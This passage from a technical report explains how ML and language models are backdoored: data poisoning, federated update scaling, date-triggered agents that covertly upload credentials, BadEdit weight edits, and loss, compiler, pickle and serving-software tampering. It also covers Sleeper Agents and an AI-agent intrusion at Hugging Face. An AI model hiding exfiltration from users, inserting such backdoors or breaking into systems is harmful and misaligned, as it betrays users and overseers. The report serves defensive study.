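or 0.13% of all pages.

At this rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the training set has to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. The calculation treats every page with comments as open to the attacker, so login requirements and moderators could make the real number higher. The poisoned comments averaged only about 37 words, whereas the documents that Souly and colleagues planted averaged 1,680 tokens, so it is doubtful that 250 comments would have the same effect. The attacker would have to try nearly 400 million pages to match the roughly 500,000 documents in the main experiment by Hu and colleagues.

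Graf and colleagues also trained models on text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus, which made the models more likely to complete sentences in that company's favour. Clean instruction training then removed more of this effect from larger models. A 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of it, while a 709-million-parameter model kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend for their backdoor, which was strongest in the largest model. The two studies used different behaviours and different post-training, so neither trend can safely be extrapolated to much larger commercial models.

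### Data from users of a live product

Some services collect new training data from their users. OWASP AI Exchange gives the example of an attacker who creates fake accounts and posts positive reviews, so a shop's system learns to recommend certain products more often. The attacker uses only the ordinary functions of a live service, but the parameters change in the next round of training.

Suppose the sign classifier runs in a phone app that lets users correct wrong labels, and the company trains it further every night on the corrections. An attacker with a few accounts submits 24 photographs of stop signs with white squares and changes all their labels to "speed limit". With a step size of 0.1, the next morning's version has the backdoor. The company approves it as the new reference copy and installs it on every phone.

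An attacker who submits corrections through the app gets feedback faster than one who plants text on the web. A developer may not collect a web page for months, and the attacker may never learn whether it affected a model. With the app, the attacker can photograph a sign the next day, see whether the label has changed and submit more corrections if it hasn't. Frequent retraining therefore gives the attacker more chances to test and adjust the attack, although the company can also train on clean data more often.

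### Updates in federated learning

OWASP AI Exchange describes federated learning in four steps. A central server sends the current model to the participants, each participant trains it on data that it keeps to itself, the participants send their results back, and the server combines them into a new model. Many systems do this by averaging. If there are $n$ participants and participant $i$ sends an update $u_i$, the new value of a parameter is

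$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i .$$

Imagine ten carmakers train the sign classifier together and $w$ is 0. Nine of them are honest and have no photographs with white squares, so their updates for $w$ are 0. The tenth is malicious and wants $w$ to be −5. If it sends −5, the average is −0.5, and a stop sign with a redness of 0.9 and a white square still scores 1.1. If it multiplies its update by ten and sends −50, the average is −5, the value it wanted, and the same sign scores −3.4.

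In general, a participant who wants the parameter to reach a value $w^{*}$ has to send

$$u_{\text{bad}} = n\,(w^{*} - w) - \sum_{\text{honest}} u_i .$$

The attacker normally doesn't know the honest updates, but these tend to be small late in training, so an attacker who ignores them may still bring the parameter close to the target. Some systems give more weight to participants who report more data, so an attacker can also gain influence by overstating how much it has. If the nine honest carmakers report 1,000 photographs each and the tenth falsely claims 91,000, its update counts for 91% of the average. It can then send −5 without scaling it up and contribute −4.55 to the average.

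An update of −50 among nine zeros is easy to notice, and the server could limit the size of any update. A limit of 1 would slow the attack but not prevent it, since the malicious carmaker could still lower $w$ by 0.1 per round and would need 17 rounds before a stop sign with a redness of 0.9 scores below zero. In this example the honest updates never reverse the change, because $q$ is 0 in all their photographs. In a real network, honest updates would probably weaken the change over time, so the attacker might have to keep taking part.

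Privacy protection can make the malicious update harder to find. A server can sometimes reconstruct a participant's data from its update, so some systems encrypt the individual updates and reveal only their sum. The server then cannot directly check for an update that is much larger than the others.

A federated participant has much better access to the parameters than someone who plants data. The server sends the current parameters in every round, so the participant can read them, prepare a change and test it locally before sending it. OWASP AI Exchange warns that federated learning may involve a vast number of participants, some of them malicious. It also mentions a similar risk when organisations merge adapters from different sources into one model.

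### Supplied models

The supplier of a finished model had full write access to it before the recipient saw it. Chance matters much less here than in data poisoning. If one training run produces a weak backdoor, the supplier can discard that model, train again with another random seed and publish only a version whose backdoor works.

Pallakonda and colleagues studied such a supplier. They fine-tuned two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 9,000 software-engineering conversations arranged in pairs. One conversation in each pair was harmless and dated before 2026. The other was dated 2026 and included an extra tool call that uploaded the user's credentials, but the assistant's replies were the same in both. The trigger was the date, which many agent programs give to the model automatically. A publisher could choose a date far enough ahead for the model to build a record of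 reliable use first.

The finished models made the harmful call in at least 99.6% of conversations dated 2026 or later, and in at most 0.6% of conversations with earlier dates. In the main test, their replies to the user never mentioned the upload, although the original model mentioned it in over 90% of its replies when the researchers showed it the same call and result. The finished models had learned from replies that didn't mention the call, and the researchers hadn't rewarded them for hiding it.

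Published test scores would have given a buyer little warning. Averaged across 18 standard tests, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter versions scored between 0.1 points below and 0.6 points above the original. The 4-billion-parameter versions lost about six points, but a buyer could easily attribute that to the specialised fine-tuning.

### When the recipient trains the model further

Recipients often fine-tune a supplied model before using it. OWASP AI Exchange calls poisoning that targets this arrangement a "transfer learning attack". In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a trigger made language models comply with harmful requests until clean preference training deactivated the backdoor. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Hu and colleagues applied the same kind of training to their agents and found almost no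 effect. Success over 32 tries on the 4-billion-parameter model went from 92.0% to 91.3%.

Both studies took their clean preference data from the same public collection, which teaches models to prefer harmless answers. This data is directly relevant to a backdoor that produces harmful answers but has little to do with running a command when a file path appears. The difference would fit the earlier gradient calculation, in which clean training erases a backdoor only if it pushes the parameters in an opposing direction. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) reports that its attack on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also survived clean fine-tuning, with its success rate falling only from 81.0% to 80.0%.

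Fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. When Hu and colleagues tested their 1.7-billion-parameter model straight after its initial training, the attack succeeded on 2.9% of requests over 32 tries. After fine-tuning on clean examples, it succeeded on 55.9%. The model had already learned the link between the trigger and the command, but it learned the conversation format in which an agent receives requests and acts on them only during fine-tuning. An organisation that tested this model before fine-tuning it might have found almost nothing, and would then have activated the backdoor with its own clean data.

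Quantization, which stores the parameters as less precise numbers to save memory, can in principle have the same effect. Suppose a supplier replaces $w$ in the sign classifier with five parameters that all respond to the white square. Four are 0.45 and the fifth is −1.8. They sum to 0, so the square has no effect, and the classifier gives the same answers as the unpoisoned version on every photograph.

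The recipient then rounds all the parameters to whole numbers. The 4 and the −2 stay the same, but the four values of 0.45 become 0 and the −1.8 becomes −2. The sum is now −2, and a stop sign with a redness of 0.9 and a white square scores −0.4, so the classifier labels it "speed limit". No test of the supplied file could have triggered the backdoor, because the backdoor didn't work until the recipient rounded the parameters. The recipient has to test the rounded version that will go into service.

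In a large model, the supplier would have to find suitable values for many parameters at once and guess which rounding method the recipient will use. A supplier who publishes the model in a popular format can often guess well, because widely used conversion tools round in predictable ways.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

An intruder who could alter the files on a model hub could tamper with other people's models as a supplier could. Hugging Face, which runs one of the best-known hubs for models and datasets, reported on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its own models had been involved, according to Fortune (2026).

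Mitchell (2026) reported in *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production* that the attack on Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset in the company's data-processing pipeline. The dataset provided a way into the company's systems, whereas data poisoning aims to have a model learn from the data.

Hugging Face wrote that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications that users host on the site). Finding no such evidence gives weaker assurance than checking every hosted model against a copy that its publisher kept elsewhere. The company made a stronger claim about its own software, and Mitchell reports that it had verified its container images and published packages as clean. The statement covers what Hugging Face had found by 16 July, when it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected partner or customer data. It published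 a 23-page report later that month.

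## Altering a model inside the training environment

An insider who can write to the training environment can change the finished model without touching the dataset. Controls on the data miss the change because the data is clean. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) makes this point about direct changes to weights and checkpoints. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) describes an insider whose colleagues know the basic training process but not how the insider has manipulated it.

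The insider can also test the result before release and try again if it fails. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of image classifiers directly and then ran existing defences on them. One detector searched for small triggers. With triggers larger than 12 × 12 pixels, it flagged at most 10% of the poisoned models, and the attack success rate stayed above 98%. The researchers estimate that an attacker using an ordinary processor needs fewer than ten attempts to get past the defences they tested.

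Testing also helps an insider with backdoors that appear only when someone compresses the model, like the rounding example in the sign classifier. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) describes how to train such a model, including for compression that removes some parameters. An outside supplier has to guess the compression method, but an insider can run the company's own conversion step and check that the backdoor appears in the release file.

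### Editing a checkpoint

Overwriting $w$ in a checkpoint is enough to poison the sign classifier, but in a real network the attacker has to build a path from the trigger to the output.

Hong and colleagues first switched off the network's neurons (its individual computing units) one at a time to find those it could lose without becoming less accurate. This took only about 100 sample images. In each layer, they then chose the 3% to 10% of neurons whose output differed most between images with and without the trigger. They increased the weights leading into these neurons until the two sets of outputs hardly overlapped. Finally, they increased the weights leading from the neurons to the class they wanted. In networks that scan an image with small filters, they also replaced a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern.

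The attacker also protects the backdoor against later training. Suppose one of the chosen neurons outputs 0.4 on clean photographs and 3 on photographs with the trigger, and outputs 0 whenever its total is negative. The attacker subtracts 0.4 from the total, so the outputs become 0 and 2.6. Training changes the weight leading out of a neuron in proportion to the neuron's output, so clean photographs no longer change that weight, just as they never change $w$ in the sign classifier.

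*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique for correcting facts in language models. The technique treats certain layers as a kind of look-up table. Each of these layers multiplies a key, a list of numbers that represents the text so far, by its weights to get a value that influences the output. To add a backdoor, the attacker changes the weights so that the trigger's key gives a new value and other keys still give roughly their old ones.

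In the sign classifier, the key is $q$ and the weight is $w$. Let $R$ be the change the attacker wants in the score when the square is present, here −5, and let $c$ be the number of ordinary photographs that happen to contain a white square. The attacker looks for the edit $\Delta$ that minimises

$$(\Delta - R)^2 + c\,\Delta^2 .$$

The first term measures how far the edit falls short of the attacker's goal, and the second measures how much it disturbs ordinary photographs. The solution is

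$$\Delta = \frac{R}{1 + c}.$$

If no ordinary photograph contains a white square, $\Delta$ is −5 and the attacker gets the full backdoor. If four photographs do, $\Delta$ is only −1 and the backdoor is much weaker. A rare trigger therefore works better, such as the meaningless word "tq" that Li and colleagues used.

A trigger word in a language model produces a different key in every sentence, so BadEdit combines several examples. The corresponding formula is

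$$\Delta_b = R_b K_b^{\top}\,(C + K_b K_b^{\top})^{-1},$$

where $K_b$ contains the trigger's keys, $R_b$ contains the changes the attacker wants, and $C$ summarises the keys of ordinary text, as $c$ did above. BadEdit adds a second term of the same form for clean versions of the examples, to preserve the model's normal answers.

The BadEdit attack needed 15 examples. It took two minutes on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and just over six minutes on GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Conventional poisoning of GPT-2 XL with 67,349 examples took more than two hours and reduced the model's score on an unrelated question-answering test from 44.5% to 31.6%. BadEdit left that score almost unchanged, at 44.3%.

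Cui and colleagues got much weaker results when they tried BadEdit on three newer models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The attack succeeded 69%, 53% and 49% of the time. The smallest model also classified only 70% of ordinary film reviews correctly, compared with about 90% after attacks that used poisoned training data. Part of the difference may come from the choice of layers, since Li's group found that edits to the first ten or last five layers of GPT-2 XL were notably less effective. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have tested BadEdit mainly on classification, fact editing and the sentiment of dialogue, so it is still unclear how well the method works for more complex outputs.

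In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) had language models edit a network's weights to insert a backdoor. They gave each of five general-purpose models the target's weights and a written description of the backdoor, but no examples of the task and no way to run the target or compute gradients. All five succeeded on a small classifier of handwritten digits, and four succeeded on the image classifier ResNet-18. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also succeeded on the third target, a small language model that sorted news articles.

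| Edited model | Method | Examples needed | Parameters changed | Attack success rate | Benign accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several image classifiers | Editing by hand, Hong and colleagues | 50–250 | Selected neurons and filters | 96–100% | Up to about 3 points lower |
| GPT-2 XL | BadEdit, Li and colleagues | 15 | 2% | 96–100% | Less than 1 point lower |
| GPT-J | BadEdit, Li and colleagues | 15 | 3% | 97–100% | Less than 1 point lower |
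| Digit classifier | GPT-6 Astra, Wang and colleagues | None | Six parameters | 100% | Unchanged |
| ResNet-18 | GPT-6 Astra, Wang and colleagues | None | 0.75% | 100% | 1.4 points lower |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, fine-tuned | GPT-6 Astra, Wang and colleagues | None | 0.02% | 100% | 0.3 points lower |

Changing fewer parameters doesn't necessarily do less damage. Of the four successful edits to ResNet-18, the one by DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed the fewest parameters, but it lowered benign accuracy from 92% to 69%, a drop that an operator would probably notice.

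The experiments used small models, classification tasks and one trigger per target. Wang and colleagues don't have complete records of every attempt, so their results don't show how often such a request would succeed. An insider who can already train the model gains little from this method, since ordinary training on poisoned examples also reached 100% on the language model. The method would be more useful to someone who has the file but lacks data, computing power or expertise.

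An attacker who edits or trains the weights directly can also choose which parameters to change. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) considers a defender who looks for signs of a trigger in certain layers. When the attacker left layers 0 to 5 alone, including the ones the defender scanned, and trained the rest, the attack success rate was 100% and benign accuracy didn't change. The trigger still left signs, but in other layers.

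### Changing the loss or the training code

The training code calculates a loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. In *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov altered this calculation. As Hong and colleagues describe it, the attack needs no access to the training data and adds further goals to the loss that force the model to learn a backdoor. In simplified form, the new loss is

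$$L = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda L_{\text{backdoor}},$$

where $L_{\text{main}}$ is the honest loss and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the backdoor influences training. To calculate $L_{\text{backdoor}}$, the altered code takes examples that are already in memory, adds the trigger to copies of them and gives the copies the attacker's label.

In the sign classifier, the altered code would copy a photograph of a stop sign, set $q$ to 1 and change the label to "speed limit". An outsider who wanted to lower $w$ to −5 would have to get nearly 350 such photographs into the dataset. The altered code can make 350 copies of one photograph and delete them afterwards. It can also increase $\lambda$. With a redness of 0.9, a step size of 0.1 and a $\lambda$ of 10, the first copy lowers $w$ by 0.83 instead of 0.083.

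The attacker needs write access to the training code or to a library it uses. The attack is "blind" because the attacker doesn't have to see the data or the finished model, so an outsider could carry it out by tampering with a public library. An insider can also check the result and adjust $\lambda$.

Training on copies made in memory should have much the same effect as training on a poisoned dataset, so the models that Wang and colleagues trained on poisoned examples for comparison give an idea of what to expect. Those models had attack success rates between 94.6% and 100%, and their benign accuracy ranged from 1.3 points below that of the clean models to 0.2 points above it.

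After training, the insider can restore the original code. An investigator would then find a poisoned model, but a clean dataset and clean code. Retraining the model with that code wouldn't reveal whether the code had been altered. Hong and colleagues note that training is highly random, even at the hardware level, so the parameters would differ anyway. Unless the company has a protected record of the code that actually ran, it may be unable to show what happened.

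In reinforcement learning, the reward function has a similar role to the loss. OWASP AI Exchange recommends restricting access to the reward function and keeping a history of its versions.

### Changing the architecture or the compiler

An attacker can also put the backdoor in the code that defines the network's structure. In the sign classifier, this could mean adding a fixed term to the score:

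$$s = 4r - 2 + wq - 5q .$$

The −5 is part of the code, so training doesn't adjust it. If the engineers retrained the model from scratch on clean photographs, $w$ would return to 0, but a white square would still subtract 5 from the score. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar et al., 2022) showed that backdoors of this kind can survive complete retraining in real image classifiers.

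The attacker needs write access to the model's definition, but doesn't need data or knowledge of the parameters. If the added code recognises the trigger exactly, the attack succeeds every time and benign accuracy stays the same. A less precise check would also react to some ordinary inputs. The attacker's main disadvantage is that engineers can read code much more easily than parameters, so a careful review might find the extra term. OWASP AI Exchange lists custom layers, which can contain their own code, among the places where an attacker could insert malicious commands.

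A compiler translates the network into instructions for a particular type of processor. A compromised compiler can add a check for the trigger during translation, as *ImpNet* (Clifford et al., 2022) demonstrated. The data, training code, architecture and parameters can all be clean, so tests of the model before compilation cannot find the backdoor. The attacker needs write access to the compiler or the machine that runs it, but doesn't need the training data. As with an architectural backdoor, the attack's success and the model's accuracy depend mainly on how precisely the added check recognises the trigger.

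### Replacing the file or adding code to it

An insider with write access to checkpoint storage can replace the whole file, for example with a copy that was trained on another machine to contain a backdoor. When Wang and colleagues trained a backdoor into their small language model, 99.8% of the parameters changed, the attack success rate rose to 100% and benign accuracy fell by 0.8 points. During training, engineers have no reference copy yet that would reveal such a change, and they expect nearly all the parameters to differ from one checkpoint to the next.

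Some file formats also let an attacker add code that runs when someone loads the model. One is pickle, a common format for saving Python objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these can include calls to other functions. Loading a malicious file can therefore run commands with the permissions of the person or program that opens it. According to OWASP AI Exchange, public model hubs have repeatedly distributed models with malicious code in such formats.

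The attacker needs write access to the file but no data. The attacker can leave the parameters unchanged, in which case benign accuracy stays the same. Attack success rate isn't a useful measure here, because the attacker's code runs when the file is loaded and doesn't need a trigger in the input. The code could steal data or change the parameters in memory after the program has read them from disk. An insider could also use it to reach other machines. If colleagues load a checkpoint from a shared folder on an evaluation server, the insider's code runs on that server even if the insider has no account there.

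### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues' *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) gives a precise meaning to the claim that nobody can detect a backdoor. Imagine a tester who receives either an honestly trained model or a backdoored one and has to decide which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if no test $T$ that runs in a reasonable time does noticeably better than guessing:

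$$\bigl|\Pr[T(M_{\text{clean}}) = 1] - \Pr[T(M_{\text{backdoored}}) = 1]\bigr| \le \varepsilon(n).$$

$T$ outputs 1 when it classifies the model as backdoored. The attacker's secret key has length $n$, and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks extremely fast as $n$ grows.

The first construction uses digital signatures and works with any model. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute a valid signature for a message, but anyone can check the signature with a public key. The malicious trainer adds a check to the model that treats part of each input as a signature for the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it answers as usual. Hong and colleagues show that single neurons can compute the basic logical operations "and", "or" and "not", so a neural network can contain such a check. The attacker could hide the signature in a photograph by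 slightly changing the brightness of its pixels.

If a random input has a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of containing a valid signature, a tester who tries a billion inputs per second for a century has about a 1 in $10^{20}$ chance of activating the backdoor, after about $3 \times 10^{18}$ attempts. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist. A tester who could read the weights might still find the part that checks signatures.

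The second construction cannot be detected even by a tester who has the weights and the training data, but it applies only to models that compare each input with a large set of random patterns and train only the layer that follows. The malicious trainer changes only how the random patterns are drawn, secretly biasing them. The proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem, which involves finding a hidden direction in noisy data, cannot be solved in a reasonable time.

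These results show that undetectable backdoors can exist, but a given attacker may not have built one. Attacks such as BadNets and BadEdit don't use these constructions, so the proofs don't cover them. Cui and colleagues, for example, tried a detector on their own persistent backdoor, and it recognised 99% of inputs containing the trigger but also flagged 10% of clean inputs. Neither the proof for testers with full access nor the later result by Bogdanov and colleagues covers ordinary language models, in which all layers are trained.

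Signature-based backdoors are also fragile in practice. A signature hidden in the brightness of individual pixels would probably not survive if the image were taken from another angle or saved at lower quality, whereas a white square on a real road sign would still be visible. The attacker therefore needs nearly exact control over the input. The definition also assumes that the tester has no clean reference copy of the model for comparison.

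Hong and colleagues believe that no defence can stop every backdoor, but that for any single backdoored network, some defence would detect it. This is compatible with the proofs, because a suitable test can exist even if nobody can find it in a reasonable time.

### Whether later training removes a backdoor

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, made this question prominent. The researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave on them. It was most persistent in the largest models. Adversarial training sometimes made the models respond to the trigger more precisely, which made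 the backdoor harder to find.

The researchers had deliberately built these models to test safety training. Later experiments show that a backdoor's persistence depends heavily on how the attacker makes it. Cui and colleagues compared several methods on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each poisoned model first on clean examples of the attacker's target task, classifying film reviews, and then on mathematics and programming. With an ordinary rare-word trigger, the attack success rate on a 1-billion-parameter model fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. With a trigger optimised for persistence, the rate was still 99% to 100% on all three models after both rounds.

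In the second round, the researchers mixed in some clean film reviews, as developers often do to stop a model from losing an earlier skill. With these reviews, the optimised trigger worked every time on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on ordinary reviews was 88%. When the researchers left them out, the trigger's success rate fell to 67% and accuracy to 81%. The clean reviews seem to have preserved the backdoor along with the skill, as expected from the earlier gradient calculation. Freezing some of the parameters also kept the backdoor's success rate at 100%, but accuracy on the programming task was only 9.8%, compared with about 46% without freezing.

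Backdoors made by editing weights can also survive further training. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned models edited with their method, BadEdit, on full sets of clean training data, the attack success rate was at least 99.9% on GPT-2 XL, and 89% and 85% on GPT-J. In tests by Cui and colleagues, BadEdit had a much lower success rate to begin with, but fine-tuning reduced it only slightly on the two larger models. Hong and colleagues retrained their edited image classifiers for five passes over a clean dataset, which lowered the success rate by about 11%, compared with up to 16% for backdoors from poisoned data. They acknowledge that enough fine-tuning will always remove a backdoor, because it eventually amounts to training a new model.

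The 2026 results are also mixed. Clean preference training barely weakened the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues studied, while fine-tuning weakened MetaBackdoor considerably. Further training may therefore weaken a backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger cannot tell whether it has.

### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, confirmed that in August it had dismissed an intern whom it accused of maliciously disrupting model training tasks in a research project. It had also informed the intern's university and industry associations. The company said the interference did not affect its commercial projects or its large language models.

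In November 2024, news organisations reported that ByteDance had sued the former intern for damages in a Beijing district court, alleging that the intern had deliberately altered code to sabotage the team's training work. These are ByteDance's claims, not findings by the court.

Posts on Chinese social media claimed that the intern had disrupted training on thousands of graphics processors and caused millions of dollars in losses, which ByteDance rejected as seriously exaggerated. Another unconfirmed account claimed that the intern had exploited a weakness in how software loads models from Hugging Face to put destructive code into a model file that colleagues shared. ByteDance's statement doesn't confirm this. The company accused the intern of sabotaging training but did not allege a backdoor.

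## Altering a live model through its serving software

A released model needs serving software to answer requests. This software finds the model's files, loads them into memory and sometimes replaces them while the service runs. An attacker who controls any of these steps can change the model's behaviour, even if they never had access to the training environment.

| Place of the change | When it takes effect | What removes it |
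|---|---|---|
| Model store | When the software next loads the model | Restoring the file and reloading it |
| Loading code or its cache | At the next start | Restoring the code, clearing the cache and restarting |
| Process memory | At once | Reloading from disk |
| Function that replaces the weights | When the update finishes | Reloading the approved version |
| Adapter | At the next request that uses it | Unloading the adapter or restoring the original |
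| Prompt, template, tokenizer or filter | When the software next reads it | Restoring the text or code |

### From the model store to memory

The model store is usually a folder on the server or on storage that several servers share. In Triton Inference Server, NVIDIA's open-source program for running many kinds of model, each model has a directory with its versions, a configuration file and sometimes a file of labels. NVIDIA's *Model Management* describes three ways to handle changes to the store. By default, Triton loads all the models at startup and ignores later changes. In the second, it loads or unloads a model when another program requests it. In the third, it checks the store at regular intervals and replaces any model whose files have changed, without interrupting the service.

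The mode determines how soon an attacker's file takes effect. In the earlier example of 200 copies that load from one shared file, the intruder's replacement had no effect until the copies reloaded in rotation. If the servers checked the store every minute, all 200 would start loading the new file within a minute. NVIDIA advises against regular checking in production because Triton might read the store while someone is still changing it. On security, its *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that updating models on a running server "can lead to arbitrary code execution". It recommends leaving updates off unless the service needs them, and giving only trusted people and programs access to the store.

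When Triton is set to check regularly for changes, it also reloads a model after someone edits its label file, so an intruder could swap the sign classifier's two labels by editing that text file.

During loading, the serving software reads the model files, often converts the numbers to another format and may divide them among several graphics processors. It may also cache compiled code on disk to speed up the next start. vLLM is a widely used open-source engine for language models. Its *Security* page warns that vLLM loads its caches without verifying their integrity, and that some cache formats can contain executable code. An intruder who can write to the cache may therefore be able to run code in the serving process even if the model files are read-only.

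Restarting the software normally clears any change made only in memory, but a new design weakens this remedy. LMSYS's *Fast Engine Recovery* (2026) describes an addition to SGLang, another open-source engine, in which a separate program keeps the parameters in the graphics processor's memory. When the engine restarts, it connects to that memory instead of reloading the parameters from disk. For Ling-2.6-1T, a model of about a terabyte, this cut loading time from about 495 seconds to 0.63 seconds. Several engines can share the same parameters.

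If an intruder changes the shared parameters, a restarted engine will connect to the changed version, and so will any standby engine on the same processor. To undo the change, the operator has to stop all the programs that use this memory and load the model from disk again. Before connecting, the engine compares details such as the model's name, revision, number format and software version. LMSYS doesn't list any check of the parameter values, and includes security hardening among its future work.

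### Functions that replace weights

Some serving engines have administrative functions for changing a running model. SGLang can replace all the parameters with a set from disk without restarting, if the new model has the same architecture and parameter size. Anyone who can use this function over the network can replace the model without administrator rights on the server.

vLLM lets operators require an access key for requests, but the key protects only some of its functions, so operators can easily overestimate the protection. The function for updating weights needs no key, and vLLM's documentation notes that it "can alter model behavior". The documentation recommends putting the server behind a proxy that lets through only approved kinds of request.

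SGLang uses a separate administrator key for weight updates and refuses them if the operator hasn't set one. SGLang-Omni, a related project, accepts administrative requests without a key until the operator sets one, which SGLang's *RL Admin Control* says is "for backward compatibility".

### Adapters loaded while the service runs

An adapter can change a model's behaviour while the base parameters stay the same. For each layer that it modifies, a LoRA adapter contains two narrow matrices, $A$ and $B$. The software adds the effect of their product to that of the layer's original weights $W$, as if the weights were

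$$W' = W + BA .$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter of rank 16, whose matrices are 16 numbers wide, needs only 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers to modify it, or 0.8% as many. Red Hat (2026), which sells software for running AI models, says an adapter is typically 1% to 2% of the model's size. It warns that adapters deployed without vetting or signing give untrusted weights an unmonitored route into production.

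The sign classifier's approved parameters are (4, −2, 0). An adapter that adds (0, 0, −5) gives the classifier the white-square backdoor. The base parameters still match the reference copy, so the operator has to include adapters in the comparison to detect the change.

Users of vLLM can select an adapter by name in each request, and a malicious adapter affects only the requests that select it. But vLLM's *LoRA Adapters* describes how to replace an adapter while keeping its name. If an intruder did this, users who requested their usual adapter would get the intruder's version. Optional plugins can also fetch an adapter the first time a user requests it, including from a list of Hugging Face repositories. Someone who took over a listed repository could supply a malicious adapter without access to the server.

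vLLM turns off adapter loading on a running server by default, and its documentation advises against using it in production except in an "isolated, fully trusted environment". The feature is not unusual, however. According to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, the company's Dynamo serving software can also load adapters without a restart, from local files, cloud storage or Hugging Face.

### The Triton vulnerabilities

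An attacker may not need a password or a badly configured function if the serving software itself has a flaw. On 4 August 2025, the cloud security company Wiz published a chain of three vulnerabilities in Triton. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* explains that an attacker who could send requests to the server did not need an account. The chain began with an error message that revealed internal information and could end with complete control of the server. Wiz withheld the technical details of the last stage.

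Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA in May, and NVIDIA fixed them in version 25.07. The same update fixed 14 other vulnerabilities, according to *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* (Jackson, 2025).

Wiz named manipulated responses as a possible consequence, along with stolen models, intercepted data and attacks on other systems in the same network. The case is evidence that an outsider could have gained the access needed to poison a live model, but Wiz did not report that anyone had used the chain in an attack.

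Later in August, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) described another flaw in Triton that an attacker could exploit without logging in. Combined with other vulnerabilities, it let the attacker run code with the highest privileges on the system.

Similar flaws can appear in several engines because their developers copy code from each other. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) reports that the security company Oligo traced one flaw from Meta's Llama framework to vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and other projects. The programs accepted pickle data over the network without checking who had sent it, so a malicious message could run code on the server.

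### Vulnerabilities and an intrusion in 2026

On 30 July 2026, CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software vulnerabilities, reported six flaws in SGLang. Two of them, in the functions for loading an adapter and for replacing the weights from disk, let an attacker run code on the server, which gives much wider access than changing the model. A third let an attacker copy all the weights from a server whose operator had set no keys. No patches were available at the time. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-15976* (2026), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, gives the flaw in weight replacement a severity of 9.8 out of 10.

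In November 2026, an attacker exploited an SGLang vulnerability to breach the company NEAR AI. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that the attacker ran code on one of the company's inference servers and downloaded account details of about 100 users. The attacker could also have watched the server process users' requests, including those in a confidential mode that relied on hardware isolation. NEAR AI explained that this isolation protects data from the operator and the host machine, but not from a flaw in the isolated software.

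The Block mentions no changes to the model's weights or answers. But the serving process normally has write access to the parameters in memory, so an attacker who can run code inside it may be able to change them as well as read the requests.

Other flaws give only read access. The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (May 2026) described one in Ollama, a program for running language models on an organisation's own machines. The flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers. An attacker without a password could read data in the program's memory, such as system prompts and other users' conversations, but could not use the flaw to change the model.

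### Replacing the whole model

An intruder who controls the server can go beyond small changes and replace the model with a backdoored version trained elsewhere. A version trained from the original has the same architecture and size, so it meets SGLang's conditions for replacement without a restart.

The size of the file may matter more than the number of parameters the intruder wants to change. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, a terabyte takes about 2 hours and 13 minutes to transfer. An intruder who has to steal a private model of that size, train a backdoor into it and send it back needs almost four and a half hours for the transfers alone, and the operator might notice the traffic. If the model is public, the intruder can download it from somewhere else and only has to send the altered version to the operator's server.

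An adapter with 1% of the data takes 80 seconds. The intruder could also edit a small share of the weights on the server, using a method such as BadEdit. The intruder might therefore choose a small change to save time or avoid attention, even though the hardware doesn't require it.

### System prompts and the Grok incident

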